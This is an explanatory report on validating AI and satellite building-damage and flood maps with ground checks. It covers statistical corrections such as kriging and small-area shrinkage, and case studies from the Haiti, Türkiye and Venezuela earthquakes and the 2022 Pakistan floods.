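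All these samples were random, but surveys in the first week are unlikely to be. Loos and colleagues ran another test in Haiti, where the non-survey data were poorest. They confined 40 surveyed cells to a single area of 54 cells, as if a team could reach only one neighbourhood, and compared G-DIF with ordinary kriging, which interpolates the survey results without any other data. When the 40 cells were scattered at random, the two methods performed about equally well. When they were clustered, ordinary kriging underestimated the damage in every one of the 1,000 samples. Far from the surveyed area, ordinary kriging can only predict the local average, whereas G-DIF uses the trend. G-DIF's error with clustered surveys was markedly lower than ordinary kriging's, though higher than its own error with scattered surveys.

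This is encouraging for an agency whose teams cannot travel widely, but all 1,000 clustered samples came from the same 54 cells, so they show only that a trend learned in that one neighbourhood carried over to the rest of the area. A neighbourhood with unusual buildings or little variation in damage might have produced the wrong trend.

Surveying one cell also takes many checks. A cell in Haiti held 145 buildings on average, so the 40 cells contained about 5,800. The invented city's 500 checks would cover three or four such cells. G-DIF can work with single buildings, as it did in Italy and New Zealand, but a yes-or-no result from one building gives much less information about its surroundings than the collapse rate of a whole block.

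### Borrowing strength across districts

In kriging, a check's relevance to a place depends on its distance from it. Another approach, which survey statisticians call small area estimation, treats districts as members of a group. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) describes it as a way to "borrow strength" where an area's own sample is tiny or empty.

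The standard version is a model that Fay and Herriot published in 1979. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, apply it to estimates that have already been through the tuned correction:

district estimate = γ × own corrected estimate + (1 − γ) × regression prediction,

with γ = σ²/(σ² + d).

The regression is fitted across all districts using, for example, the share of buildings flagged in each. The variance of the district's own estimate is d, and σ² measures how widely the true values scatter around the regression. The larger d is relative to σ², the closer the district's estimate moves to the regression's prediction.

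Suppose the true number of buildings destroyed in each district of the invented city typically differs from the regression prediction by 60, and the regression is well estimated.

| Checks in the district | Standard error, own checks with tuned correction | Weight on own estimate (γ) | Typical error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 214 | 0.07 | 58 |
| 10 | 117 | 0.21 | 53 |
| 50 | 52 | 0.57 | 39 |

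Shrinkage cuts the error for a district with three checks by almost three quarters, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the regression. The district's checks reduce its typical error only from 60 to 58.

The formula needs a value for the variance d, and three checks are too few to estimate it. If all three buildings are intact and unflagged, d appears to be zero, and the method puts full weight on its least reliable estimates. Using a variance pooled over many districts avoids this. The model also assumes that the direct estimates are roughly normally distributed and that the regression describes the districts well. Kawano and colleagues warn that these assumptions matter most in the small groups that rely most on the model.

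Shrinkage lowers the average error over all districts but raises the error in unusual ones. Suppose 400 buildings collapsed in a district but the damage isn't visible from above, so the regression predicts only 100. If the ten ground checks there get a weight of 0.21, the estimate averages about 162. An agency that allocated aid by these estimates would send too little to the district where the AI was most wrong.

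### Shrinking the correction

Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing*, shrink the measured bias of the AI instead of the final estimate. Full correction removes the bias at the cost of a lot of noise, so they put some of it back when the data suggest that the biases are small. If biases vary around an average μ with variance A, and τ² is the variance of the measured bias in one district, the method subtracts

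μ + A/(A + τ²) × (measured bias − μ)

from the AI count. It estimates μ and A from all the districts together, which is what "empirical Bayes" means.

In the invented city, the average bias is 17 flags too many per district. Suppose the bias varies between districts with a standard deviation of 40. Ten checks measure a district's bias with a standard error of 139, so the weight A/(A + τ²) is only 0.08. If the ten checks in a district with 200 flags find one missed building and no other errors, full correction doubles the estimate to 400. The shrunken correction is close to zero, so the estimate stays at 200, with a standard error of 38.

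Ling and colleagues tested the method on 298 pairs of language models, estimating how often people prefer one model's answers to the other's. They used human votes for a fifth of the comparisons and an AI's predictions for the rest. The 90% intervals based on predictions alone missed the right answer 65% of the time. When the method assumed normally distributed biases, its intervals missed 11% of the time and were about 23% narrower than those from the tuned correction. A more flexible version, which estimates the shape of the distribution from the data, gave even narrower intervals, but they missed 15% of the time. Ling and colleagues suspect that small samples of yes-or-no votes contributed to the higher miss rate, and a district with ten checks has the same problem. For average customer ratings of 200 food products, the flexible version's intervals were 17% narrower than those from the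 tuned correction and missed only 3.7% of the time.

The method assumes that nothing known about a district suggests whether its bias is larger or smaller than the others'. This assumption fails for damage maps because the AI's bias depends on how much was destroyed. In the district with 400 destroyed buildings and 288 flags, the true bias is −112. Shrinking it towards +17 gives an average estimate of about 281 destroyed buildings. Ling and colleagues prove that their intervals can still be right on average when bias and truth are related, but even then the intervals can fail repeatedly in the worst-hit districts.

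The Fay–Herriot regression handles this case better. If the AI's error rates are the same in every district, the share of buildings flagged rises in a straight line with the share destroyed. A regression across districts can estimate that line, and would predict about 400 destroyed buildings from 288 flags. The regression fails when the error rates differ between districts.

### Field photos and crop cuts

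Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, likewise correct each group's predictions and then shrink the results toward the original predictions. They aim for a low average error across groups. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) warns that such shrinkage can undermine the confidence interval for any single group. It proposes using data from all groups to learn how to recalibrate the AI, then correcting each group's estimate with only that group's checks.

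*Scalable Vision-Guided Crop Yield Estimation* (Li, Irgau and colleagues, 2026) applies this division of labour to crop insurance in Africa, where payments depend on the average yield in a zone. The costly checks are crop cuts, in which workers harvest and weigh small sample plots in a field. The cheap data are photographs of fields taken at harvest. A vision model predicted each field's yield from its photo, and a regression adjusted the predictions for the field's location. The researchers fitted one regression per state or province, because a single zone had too few fields and a whole country was too varied. They then used the tuned method to correct each zone's average with its own crop cuts. If the shared regression fits a zone poorly, the zone's estimate becomes less precise but remains unbiased in large samples.

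The data covered nearly 20,000 fields, with at least 20 in every zone. The table shows how well the photo model explained differences in yield (R², where 1 is perfect) and how much the photos increased the effective number of crop cuts.

| Crop and harvest | Zones | R² across all zones | R² within a zone | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice, Nigeria 2022 | 29 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 73% |
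| Maize, Zambia 2023 | 126 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 12% |
| Maize, Zambia 2024 | 342 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 12% |
| Maize, Zimbabwe 2024 | 87 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 23% |

The photo model was much better at telling good zones from bad ones than at ranking fields within a zone, but only ranking fields within a zone makes the estimate of that zone's average more precise. Similarly, an agency that relies on a citywide accuracy score can misjudge how much an AI will improve estimates for a single district.

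The maize gains are close to what the within-zone R² predicts. For rice, the same formula predicts a gain of roughly 19%. The reported gain is 73%, but this is very uncertain because there were only 29 zones. The researchers also had no fields with photos alone, so they simulated four for every crop cut by resampling the fields they had. The 95% intervals contained the right answer in 92% to 95% of cases.

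Sharing the recalibration protects each zone's estimate from errors elsewhere, but each zone still needs enough checks of its own. In a district with three checks, the standard error would still be above 200 buildings. With so few checks, the agency has to either accept the stronger assumptions of shrinkage or kriging or send more inspectors.

### Testing on held-out checks

An analyst can test all these methods by hiding some checks, predicting them from the rest and comparing the predictions with the hidden checks. Cross-validation, like cross-prediction, hides one group of checks, or fold, at a time. The result depends heavily on how the analyst forms the folds.

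Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, used simulated maps of forest biomass in the Amazon to compare ways of hiding surveyed places to test a map. When surveyed places are clustered, random folds overstate the map's accuracy, because each hidden place has a surveyed neighbour and most of the map does not. When surveyed places are spread at random, hiding whole blocks of land understates it, because the test uses larger gaps than the map has to fill. They cite a global map of soil worms that explained 46% of the variation under random folds and 19% under spatial ones. *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026), which predicts non-return rates for census tracts, reports a typical error of 3.9 percentage points with random folds and 5.0 with entire regions withheld.

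Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend an independent random sample of the mapped area where possible. Otherwise, the distances between hidden and remaining checks should match those between unsurveyed and surveyed places on the map. This is impossible if the survey is badly clustered. If all the surveyed cells lie in one neighbourhood, no choice of folds can test predictions for the other side of the city.

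Small test sets also give imprecise estimates of a map's error. With 20 randomly chosen test cells and roughly normal errors, the measured mean squared error has a standard error of about a third of its value. Testing two maps on the same cells makes the comparison between them more precise, because much of the chance variation affects both.

Testing district estimates is harder, because the hidden checks do not give a district's true total. If an agency hides five of a district's ten checks, their average has a standard error of nearly ten percentage points, far more than the typical error of the shrunken estimate. The comparison is useful only when averaged over many districts, and it has to allow for the noise in the hidden checks. Kawano and colleagues derive a cross-validation score that does so for random samples. In their tests on AI evaluation data, the score worked as well as a separate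 validation sample on the same budget for choosing between direct and smoothed estimates, and it gave a far more accurate estimate of the remaining error.

An agency that works in waves can also test the map at no extra cost. Before the second wave leaves, it saves the map's predictions for the buildings on the list, then compares them with what the inspectors find. Loos and colleagues (2022) recommend monitoring new field data in this way and updating the model when the errors are high. Such a test can show that a map or a set of district estimates is reliable on average, but to find out whether one district's figure is right, the agency has to check more buildings there.

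## What ground surveys showed after earthquakes

The calculations so far assume that inspectors make no mistakes and can find the map entry for every building they visit. After the earthquakes in Haiti in 2010 and Türkiye in 2023, ground teams gathered enough data to test both the damage maps and these assumptions.

### Haiti's damage seen from above

A magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck near Port-au-Prince on 12 January 2010. A satellite photographed the city the next day at a resolution of 50 centimetres, and aircraft photographed it at 15 centimetres from 17 January. Automatic methods were still experimental, so people searched the images for damage. The case therefore shows how much damage is visible from above, whether a person or an AI assesses the images.

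Lemoine, Corbane and colleagues (2013) compared the resulting counts in *Intercomparison and validation of building damage assessments*. The World Bank, the UN satellite service UNOSAT and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre worked jointly from the aerial photographs. In an area of about 25 by 15 kilometres, they counted 39,814 buildings with very heavy damage (grade 4 on the European Macroseismic Scale) or destruction (grade 5). From satellite images of the same area, the Chinese Academy of Sciences had counted 4,712 such buildings and contributors to the volunteer map OpenStreetMap had counted 5,100, each about one eighth of the aerial count.

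Multiplying the counts by eight would have corrected the total but not their geographic distribution. Lemoine and colleagues compared the OpenStreetMap and aerial counts within small neighbourhoods and found a correlation below 0.5 in more than half of them.

GEO-CAN, a network of more than 600 volunteer earthquake experts from 23 countries, did the World Bank's share of the aerial work. According to the World Bank's *Post-Disaster Building Damage Assessment Using Satellite and Aerial Imagery Interpretation*, the volunteers spent over 3,000 hours on the photographs and marked close to 30,000 buildings as grade 4 or 5. An independent assessment, based partly on field data, found that over 90% of these marks were right. But the joint count put about a fifth of nearly 300,000 buildings in these two grades, roughly twice as many as the volunteers had marked.

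Because their instructions stressed accuracy, the volunteers left out many severely damaged buildings. If the joint total was right, GEO-CAN had a precision above 90% but a recall of about 45%. Checking only the marked buildings would have revealed the precision but not the recall.

Not everyone was willing to use the results, even though their precision was good. ImageCat, the company that organized the network, later interviewed potential users, many of them at the World Bank. Some distrusted the data because it did not seem to match what people had found on the ground.

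### What a roof view leaves out

Many buildings in Port-au-Prince had a soft-storey collapse, in which an open or weak ground floor gives way and the stiffer upper floors drop onto it. The roof can look almost normal from directly above. Other buildings "pancaked", with floors falling flat onto one another. Analysts also missed damage behind trees and neighbouring buildings, and they could not reliably identify moderate damage. Lemoine and colleagues therefore combined grade 3 (substantial to heavy damage) with the lower grades when they tested the map.

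Oblique photographs, taken at an angle from an aircraft, show the sides of buildings and reveal some soft-storey collapses. But when engineers checked a set of these photographs in the field, they found that analysts using them had also underestimated the share of buildings with grades 4 and 5.

ImageCat used field visits and oblique photographs to estimate the damage missed in the vertical images. In some cases, the number of buildings with measurable damage was at least double the number marked as grade 4 or 5. The ratio varied with location and land use, so ImageCat produced separate tables for different kinds of neighbourhood. The joint team used these tables to extend its count to the lower grades, which is a form of two-phase sampling.

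Measuring height is another way around the problem, because a building that loses its ground floor also loses a few metres of height. *Post-Earthquake Damage Mapping via Remote Sensing* (Taşkın, Musaoğlu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Hong and colleagues that compared roof heights before and after the 2023 earthquakes in Kahramanmaraş, Türkiye. The study assessed 48,092 buildings within an hour and found that 2,709 had collapsed. The researchers checked 361 buildings in street-level photographs, and the floor-level accuracy was 93%. This method can't detect cracked columns or damaged walls in a building still at its full height.

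### A ground sample of 86 cells

The joint count in Haiti contributed to an estimate of reconstruction costs for a donor conference on 31 March 2010. There was too little time for a full ground survey before the conference, so the three organizations and Haiti's national mapping centre surveyed a sample. The fieldwork ran from 8 March to 7 May and was unfinished when the donors met.

The planners divided the area into 2,150 cells of 200 by 200 metres and sorted them into four strata by building density (high, or medium to low) and damage density (high or low). They then drew 86 cells at random, in proportion to the size of each stratum. The number came from a textbook formula,

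n = z² × p × (1 − p) / c²,

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, p is the expected share (0.5 is the most cautious choice) and c is the margin of error. With a margin of 10.6 percentage points, n is 86.

The formula assumes independent yes-or-no answers, but inspectors visited 6,492 buildings, about 75 per cell, and neighbouring buildings tend to suffer similar damage. The margin of 10.6 points would be right only if all the buildings in a cell were in the same state. Treating all 6,492 buildings as independent would give a margin of 1.2 points, which is far too small. If buildings in a cell have the correlation of 0.2 used earlier for buildings in one street, the sample gives about as much information as 410 independent buildings, and the margin is about 4.9 points.

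The sample was probably large enough to estimate one percentage for the whole area, and to do so more precisely than its own formula implied. But the survey also had to measure how often the map was right about each damage grade in each kind of neighbourhood, which the formula doesn't account for. A stratum with a tenth of the cells would have received only about nine of those sampled.

Matching the visited buildings to the aerial map was a larger problem. Inspectors carried printed aerial images, numbered each building they visited and recorded its position. Each day of fieldwork required a day of office work to verify the locations. The points on the map showed where buildings had stood before the earthquake, and in flattened blocks it was practically impossible to tell which heap of rubble belonged to which point. Only 4,329 of the 6,492 buildings (67%) could be matched to a point on the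 map.

Matching failed most often in shanty areas and heavily destroyed blocks, so the unmatched third of the visited buildings was not a random sample. The map gave the right grade for 73% of the matched buildings. Its accuracy over all visited buildings was therefore between 49%, if it was wrong about every unmatched building, and 82%, if it was right about every one. This range is much wider than the sampling error, and visiting more cells would not have narrowed it.

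### Three accuracy scores for one map

Other researchers tested the same aerial map in two more ways. One group assessed 1,247 buildings in 60 city blocks from oblique photographs. Another drove through the city with four webcams on a car and graded 168 buildings from the video. In the table, "heavy damage" means grade 4 or 5. The counts are calculated from the percentages that Lemoine and colleagues published.

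| Reference | Buildings | Heavy damage on the map | Heavy damage in the reference | Precision | Recall | Overall accuracy | Accuracy of a map with no heavy damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground visits | 4,329 | 1,230 | 809 | 44% | 67% | 73% | 81% |
| Oblique photographs | 1,247 | 293 | 318 | 69% | 64% | 79% | 74% |
| Video from a car | 168 | 52 | 41 | 73% | 93% | 88% | 76% |

The highest score came from a survey by car, which was the weakest test. The survey was not a probability sample, because the car could record only buildings that faced a passable road with no wall or fence in the way. It included only four buildings with grade 4 damage, and the map showed the correct grade for one of them.

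Lemoine and colleagues note that the oblique photographs and the ground visits gave similar figures for overall accuracy, and they suggest that such photographs could replace ground checks. The counts of heavily damaged buildings are a reason for caution, because the photographs implied raising the map's count by 9%, while the ground visits implied cutting it by a third. Part of this gap may come from the choice of blocks, since the photograph sample included about equal numbers from each type of land use. But aerial photographs also miss some of the same things as the map they are supposed to test.

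Ground inspectors found that 46% of the buildings marked "destroyed" had grade 3 damage or less. Some of these may be matching errors, in which an inspector's record of a standing house was attached to the point for a collapsed one next door. Such errors make a map look less accurate than it is.

If the ground visits are taken at face value, the aerial map would have saved few checks. The best tuning weight is the share of marked buildings that had heavy damage (44%) minus the share of unmarked buildings that did (9%), or 0.35. Since this is below one half, full correction would have been less precise than ignoring the map. The squared correlation between the map and the ground visits is 0.17, so a tuned estimate would have needed about 17% fewer random checks, compared with 28% fewer for the AI in the invented city. Trained people made the map from 15-centimetre photographs, which are sharper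 than the satellite images most AI systems receive.

### The house-to-house survey

Between March and July 2010, Haiti's public works ministry inspected about 400,000 houses with help from the engineering firm Miyamoto International and others. Engineers tagged each house green (habitable), yellow (in need of repair) or red (destroyed or dangerous) and estimated its damage as a percentage. Lemoine and colleagues compared these estimates with the aerial map. In the area they studied, the engineers had found at least 60% damage in 37,914 houses, and the map marked almost 40,000 buildings as grade 4 or 5.

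Estimated replacement costs were also close, at $2.43 billion from the aerial count and $2.26 billion from the survey. A 7% error is small for a donor conference, and the aerial estimate was ready in time.

The match was much weaker locally. Lemoine and colleagues divided the area into 30,992 cells of 50 by 50 metres. The two counts were equal in 53% of the cells, the aerial count was higher in 21%, and the ground count was higher in 25%. The 53% overstates how well the two sources agreed about damage. The aerial map had marked buildings in only about 10,600 cells, so at least three quarters of the equal counts must come from cells where neither source recorded heavy damage.

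In the shanty areas, the aerial and ground totals were nearly identical (13,449 and 13,334), but the counts were equal in only 34% of cells. If the ground survey was right, the aerial count was 31% too high in commercial areas and 36% too low in industrial ones.

The survey had errors of its own. Inspectors missed heavily damaged houses in informal neighbourhoods, possibly because rubble blocked the way. They assessed some houses only from the road, and gave several labels to one building while leaving its neighbours without any. Of the red-tagged houses, 7% had recorded damage of 0–1%.

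The two sources also counted different things. The survey inventoried the structures that remained, so it left out many of the buildings reduced to rubble, which are the easiest to see from the air. But it included internal damage, which aerial photographs don't show. It also came closer to counting households, while the aerial map counted roofs. Because some of these differences raised the survey's total relative to the map's and others lowered it, the agreement between the totals is weak evidence that either was correct.

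The two ground surveys also give different estimates of the aerial map's error. The aerial count was about 50% too high compared with the matched buildings in the 86 cells, but only 5% too high compared with the house-to-house survey. Methods such as G-DIF, which treat survey results as exact, would produce quite different damage maps depending on which survey they used.

### Türkiye, 2023

By February 2023, when two earthquakes struck southeastern Türkiye, several organizations could publish damage maps within days. *Turkey Earthquake Report* (Robinson, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) used AI on images from the first three days to estimate that 3,849 buildings in four cities had been damaged or destroyed. Analysts at Copernicus, the European Union's Earth-observation programme, mapped damage in 20 cities by eye, and a NASA team used radar. The Turkish environment ministry inspected buildings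 on the ground and published grades for about 1.3 million.

*The EEFIT Remote Sensing Reconnaissance Mission for the February 2023 Turkey Earthquakes* (Voelker, Milillo and colleagues, 2024) compared Microsoft's AI damage map with the Copernicus map and the official ground survey. EEFIT is a British team of engineers who study earthquake damage on site. The AI map had a correlation of 0.62 with the Copernicus map, which was made by people looking at similar images, but only 0.29 with the survey, which was made by people who visited the buildings. By the formula for the tuned correction, a correlation of 0.29 would reduce the number of random checks needed by about 8%. This figure is only a rough guide, because the AI map recorded the percentage of each building that was damaged, while the survey used grades.

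The Copernicus map correlated better with the official survey, at 0.65. When Voelker and colleagues reduced both to "collapsed" or "standing", the two agreed on 96.1% of buildings, but the map missed 50.3% of those the ministry recorded as collapsed. As in the invented city, overall agreement was high because so many buildings were still standing.

The 30-metre pixels of the NASA radar map were too coarse to show damage to single buildings. A separate computer model classified individual buildings from sharper radar images. It missed 3.7% of the collapsed buildings on the Copernicus map but 23% of those in the official survey. Its overall accuracy against the official survey was 59%, so it also produced many false alarms.

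EEFIT's inspectors gave one building in Antakya grade 4 because its sides were badly damaged, but the AI, which relied on a view of the roof, scored its damage as 0%.

Some of the disagreement, however, comes from definitions. Copernicus used the class "destroyed" and the ministry used "collapsed". The ministry also had a separate class for buildings that needed demolition, which Voelker and colleagues had to count as standing. Counting them as standing makes sense for a rescue team, which is looking for people under rubble, but an agency that provides shelter would count them as lost.

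The data also came from different dates. The Copernicus images were from 7 to 9 February, and the version of the official survey that Voelker and colleagues used was last updated on 20 February. The ministry kept adding inspections and changing grades for about a month, presumably in part because residents objected to its findings. EEFIT's inspectors worked from 13 to 17 March.

EEFIT also had trouble matching its surveyed buildings to the AI map, because locations recorded by phones can be wrong between tall buildings. The team compared its field photographs with street-level and satellite images to find each building on the map, and succeeded for 206 of the 330 structures it had surveyed (62%). For these 206, the two ground surveys, by EEFIT and the ministry, agreed more closely than any other pair of sources. In a broader comparison, however, they agreed on whether a building had collapsed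 in only 76.5% of cases.

EEFIT's sample cannot be used to estimate accuracy for the whole region. The team chose cities with varied damage, where it could learn most about how buildings fail, and then visited the ones it could reach.

*Complementarity of Field and Remote Sensing Based Damage Assessments* (Puerto, van den Homberg and colleagues, 2023) compared three estimates of lost shelter in Antakya. The Netherlands Red Cross's automated assessment of images from February identified 59% of the damage that the ministry recorded on site. People who examined images from April found 24% more damage than the automated method, or about 73% of the ministry's total.

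In the last comparison, people may see more than a program does, but the city had also changed by April, so the 24% does not measure how much better people are. The official figure also measures something different, because inspectors judged whether a building was still usable, while the images showed the state of its roof. A better model could close only part of the gap between 59% and 100%, because some of those buildings had become unusable though their roofs were sound.

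Microsoft's map flagged only 43% of the damaged Turkish health facilities, partly because it left out rubble that had fallen outside a building's outline. Robinson and colleagues report that this figure rose to 71% when the evaluators counted predicted damage over an area instead, but this also flagged more undamaged facilities. The map's agreement with a similar one from Google was only fair, at 0.32 for individual buildings and 0.38 for areas, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

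### AI that learns from images

Newer systems are faster and easier to use, but most still learn from labels that people assign by looking at images. Analysts who use Microsoft's HASTE platform label the training data this way, and usually the test data too. The published precision and recall therefore measure agreement with an expert's reading of the image, as Robinson and colleagues acknowledge.

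Suppose an analyst marks half of the buildings that collapsed, about the share that Copernicus found in Türkiye, and an AI finds 90% of that half. Unless the AI also flags some that the analyst missed, it finds 45% of all collapsed buildings, but its recall measured against the analyst's labels is 90%.

For Black River in Jamaica, HASTE's report estimated 31,000 damaged buildings, with a 95% confidence interval of 26,000 to 37,000. The interval accounts for the limited number of buildings that the analysts checked in the images, but not for damage that wasn't visible in them.

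The damage map was much more accurate for the tornado that hit Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in March 2023 than for the Turkish health facilities. Checked against field data that Microsoft's lab had, it had a precision of 86% and a recall of 80%. Tornadoes tear off roofs, so their damage is probably easier to see from above than an earthquake's. The result is therefore a reason to expect good maps after other tornadoes, but not after earthquakes.

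The timing of ground checks also matters. After Cyclone Gezani struck Toamasina, Madagascar, in 2026, the lab mapped parts of the city in February and again in March. Many buildings that the model classified as damaged in February appeared undamaged in March. Robinson and colleagues list repairs, cleanup, changes in visibility and inconsistent predictions as possible reasons. They say that telling these apart would require validated error rates. If inspectors had visited in March to check the February map, they could have counted repaired buildings as false alarms.

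Drones take much sharper images than satellites, with each pixel typically covering a patch of ground two to five centimetres wide. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes the first AI system to assess drone images during real disasters. After Hurricanes Debby and Helene, the system assessed 415 buildings in Florida in about 18 minutes, and researchers inspected its output before it went to emergency managers.

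The model was trained on drone images in which 130 people had labelled 21,716 buildings. On four disasters that were not in its training data, it had a macro F1 score of 0.554. This score combines precision and recall for each of five damage classes and averages the results, so rare classes count as much as common ones. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing scored 0.175.

Those tests compared the model's output with labels made from images, not from ground visits. Manzini and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the two kinds of label are inconsistent, and say that researchers must measure the agreement between them before practitioners can trust the system. The matching problem can also arise before any ground visit. Manzini and colleagues found that building outlines often failed to line up with the drone images, which reduced performance by at least 39% until someone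 adjusted the outlines by hand.

Practitioners showed little interest in these questions. In a training course for 91 of them, only one question was about how well the model performed. Most wanted to know whether its output would fit their existing software and procedures.

Cioppa and colleagues, writing in October 2026, argue that researchers have not agreed on what the task is. Some models classify small images by whether they contain a damaged building, others label every pixel, and others first find each building and then grade it. With the first approach, a negative result can mean either an intact building or no building. Cioppa and colleagues prefer the third because it gives a result for each building. It is also the most useful for ground checks, since inspectors visit individual buildings.

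They also object to the class "possibly damaged", which Copernicus and others use. It describes an analyst's uncertainty rather than the state of a building, so an inspector cannot confirm it. Some researchers count these buildings as intact. An agency could instead treat them as a separate stratum and use the ground checks to find out how many are damaged.

### Myanmar and Venezuela

Microsoft's lab also mapped damage after the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, but Robinson and colleagues report no ground check of the result. The earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 that struck Venezuela on 24 June 2026 led to satellite maps and a large inspection campaign.

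Microsoft's map flagged 8,400 of about 72,000 buildings along the coast of La Guaira as damaged and left another 3,000 unassessed because of cloud. Using radar, NASA estimated that the earthquakes had probably damaged or destroyed 58,870 buildings across the whole affected region. Critica's *¡Impacto total! La NASA reporta 59,000 edificios dañados en Venezuela* (2026) reported that NASA called this estimate preliminary and said nobody had yet validated it.

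The ground figures came more slowly. By 21 July, inspectors had assessed about 7,000 buildings in La Guaira and found at least 3,237 of them habitable (CiudadCCS, *Evalúan cerca de 7 mil edificaciones tras doblete sísmico en La Guaira*, 2026). Also in July, Miyamoto International, which had worked on Haiti's house-to-house survey, began inspecting about 10,000 damaged buildings in La Guaira to see which ones owners could repair (El Carabobeño, *Miyamoto International inspecciona cerca de 10.000 edificios en La Guaira*, 2026). By 9 August, the government had inspected 51,124 buildings nationwide, and most had no serious damage (La Verdad, *Gobierno inspecciona más de 51.000 edificaciones tras los terremotos*, 2026). By 24 September, the total had passed 65,000 inspections, about 20,000 of them in La Guaira (CiudadCCS, *Se han realizado 65 mil inspecciones en siete estados tras sismos*, 2026).

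These numbers are not directly comparable with the maps. More than half of the first 7,000 buildings in La Guaira had not been declared habitable, while Microsoft's map flagged 12% of cloud-free buildings. The first stage of the campaign concentrated on damaged structures, so its results do not represent the whole coast. As in Antakya, "not habitable" and "visibly damaged from above" are also different conditions.

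Linking the inspection records to the map building by building would show how many flags were right among the flagged buildings that inspectors visited. It would show much less about the roughly 60,600 cloud-free buildings without a flag, because inspectors probably visited those mainly where residents or officials already suspected damage. Inspecting a random sample of 300 of these unflagged buildings would fill this gap. If inspectors found no damage in any of them, the "three divided by n" rule would put the number of damaged buildings that the map had missed below about 600.

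## What checks showed in floods

Inspectors could draw that sample in Venezuela weeks after the earthquakes and still learn a good deal, because collapsed buildings remain until someone clears them. But floodwater drains away or moves downstream, so inspectors who arrive a week after a satellite image was taken may find dry land where the map correctly showed water.

Roth, Bauer-Marschallinger and colleagues (2023) studied the 2022 floods in Pakistan in *Sentinel-1-based analysis of the severe flood over Pakistan 2022*. They used an automatic method to map the water each time Sentinel-1, a European radar satellite, flew the same path over the worst-hit provinces.

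| Date in 2022 | Flooded area (km²) | Least share of the 30 August flood that had dried |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | 8,448 | – |
| 30 August | 18,047 | – |
| 11 September | 12,013 | 33% |
| 23 September | 6,331 | 65% |

Suppose the map of 30 August was perfect, and inspectors visited a random sample of its flooded places on 23 September. They would find at least 65% of them dry and could report this as a commission error rate of 65%. An agency that used these checks to correct the flooded area would wrongly subtract more than 11,700 km². The true share of dry places would be higher than 65%, because some of the water on the later map had reached new land in the south.

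*Improved flood mapping for efficient policy design* (2023) describes a field survey in Sindh province from 24 to 27 November. Most cropland had dried naturally or after pumping, but around Mehar the water was still about two feet deep, so people could not return home or sow crops. A survey this late can't show whether the August map was right, but it can help an agency plan winter food aid.

### Evidence that outlasts the water

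Inspectors rarely arrive while the water is at its highest, so checks have to rely on other evidence, and each kind measures something different.

| Evidence | What it measures | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| High-water marks, such as mud lines and debris on walls | Highest water level at one spot | No date, and rain or cleaning removes them |
| River gauges | Water level at one point on a river, over time | No direct view of the floodplain, and floods can destroy them |
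| Drone images | Visible water at the time of the flight | Small area, with water hidden under trees |
| Residents' reports | Whether, when and how deep water reached a place | Fading memory and uneven coverage |
| Insurance claims | Cost of damage to insured property | No record of uninsured losses or of floods that did no damage |

One high-water mark can be used to estimate how deep the water was at many buildings. If a mud line on a school wall is 52.3 metres above sea level, a nearby house with its floor at 51.8 metres probably stood in half a metre of water, unless an embankment protected it. The calculation requires accurate ground heights, since an error of half a metre could mean the house stayed dry. High-water marks are also only sometimes available in floodplains, according to *Evaluation of Performance Measures for Qualifying Flood Models with Satellite Observations* (2024),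 although the French flood service Vigicrues collects them during floods.

A high-water mark records the flood's peak, which may have come two days after the satellite passed. A fair comparison therefore uses a map of the flood's greatest extent rather than one made from a single satellite pass.

Gauges can reveal floods that satellites missed entirely. A study of nearly 2,000 European gauges estimated that a pair of Sentinel-1 satellites could have observed only about 58% of floods (cited in Wagner, Bauer-Marschallinger and colleagues, 2026, *The fully-automatic Sentinel-1 Global Flood Monitoring service*).

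### Was a third of Pakistan under water?

At the end of August 2022, Pakistan's climate minister, Sherry Rehman, said that floods had submerged a third of the country (Sands, *Pakistan floods*, BBC News). The European Space Agency's *Pakistan inundated* (2022), a web page with a radar image of the flood, repeats "more than a third" and attributes it to a Pakistani government official. The copy that the news site Phys.org posted on 1 September lacks this attribution. Business Standard's *Over one-third of Pakistan underwater amid its worst floods in history* then credited the figure to the agency's satellite images, although the agency's text contains no measured area. The US Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's 2022 Floods and Implications for U.S. Interests* (2022) still included the figure on 28 October.

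UNOSAT, the UN satellite centre, measured the flooded area. Its *Satellite detected water extents between 01 and 29 August 2022 over Pakistan* shows about 75,000 km² of flooded land in the 793,000 km² analysed, or 9.5%. A later UNOSAT map covering both July and August, ReliefWeb's *Satellite detected water extents between 1 July and 31 August 2022* (2022), shows about 85,000 of 800,000 km², or 11%. UNOSAT described both maps as preliminary and not yet validated in the field, and asked users to send ground feedback. USAID's *USG Pakistan Floods Fact Sheet 7* (2022) gives the larger figure in square miles, but it cites UNOSAT, so it isn't independent confirmation.

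A difference in definitions could explain much of the gap. ReliefWeb's *Pakistan Floods 2022* (2022) repeated that a third of the country was under water and, in the same sentence, counted 80 officially "disaster-hit" districts. A district can qualify when only part of it floods, so the combined area of these districts could easily reach a third of the country. It is unclear whether Rehman was referring to districts, and the BBC reported the statement as being about submerged land.

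Counting all land that flooded at any time doesn't explain the gap, because UNOSAT's totals are already cumulative. Cumulative totals can be much larger than single-day ones. In the radar maps by Roth and colleagues, 30,492 km² flooded at least once between 10 August and 23 September, 1.7 times the area under water on 30 August.

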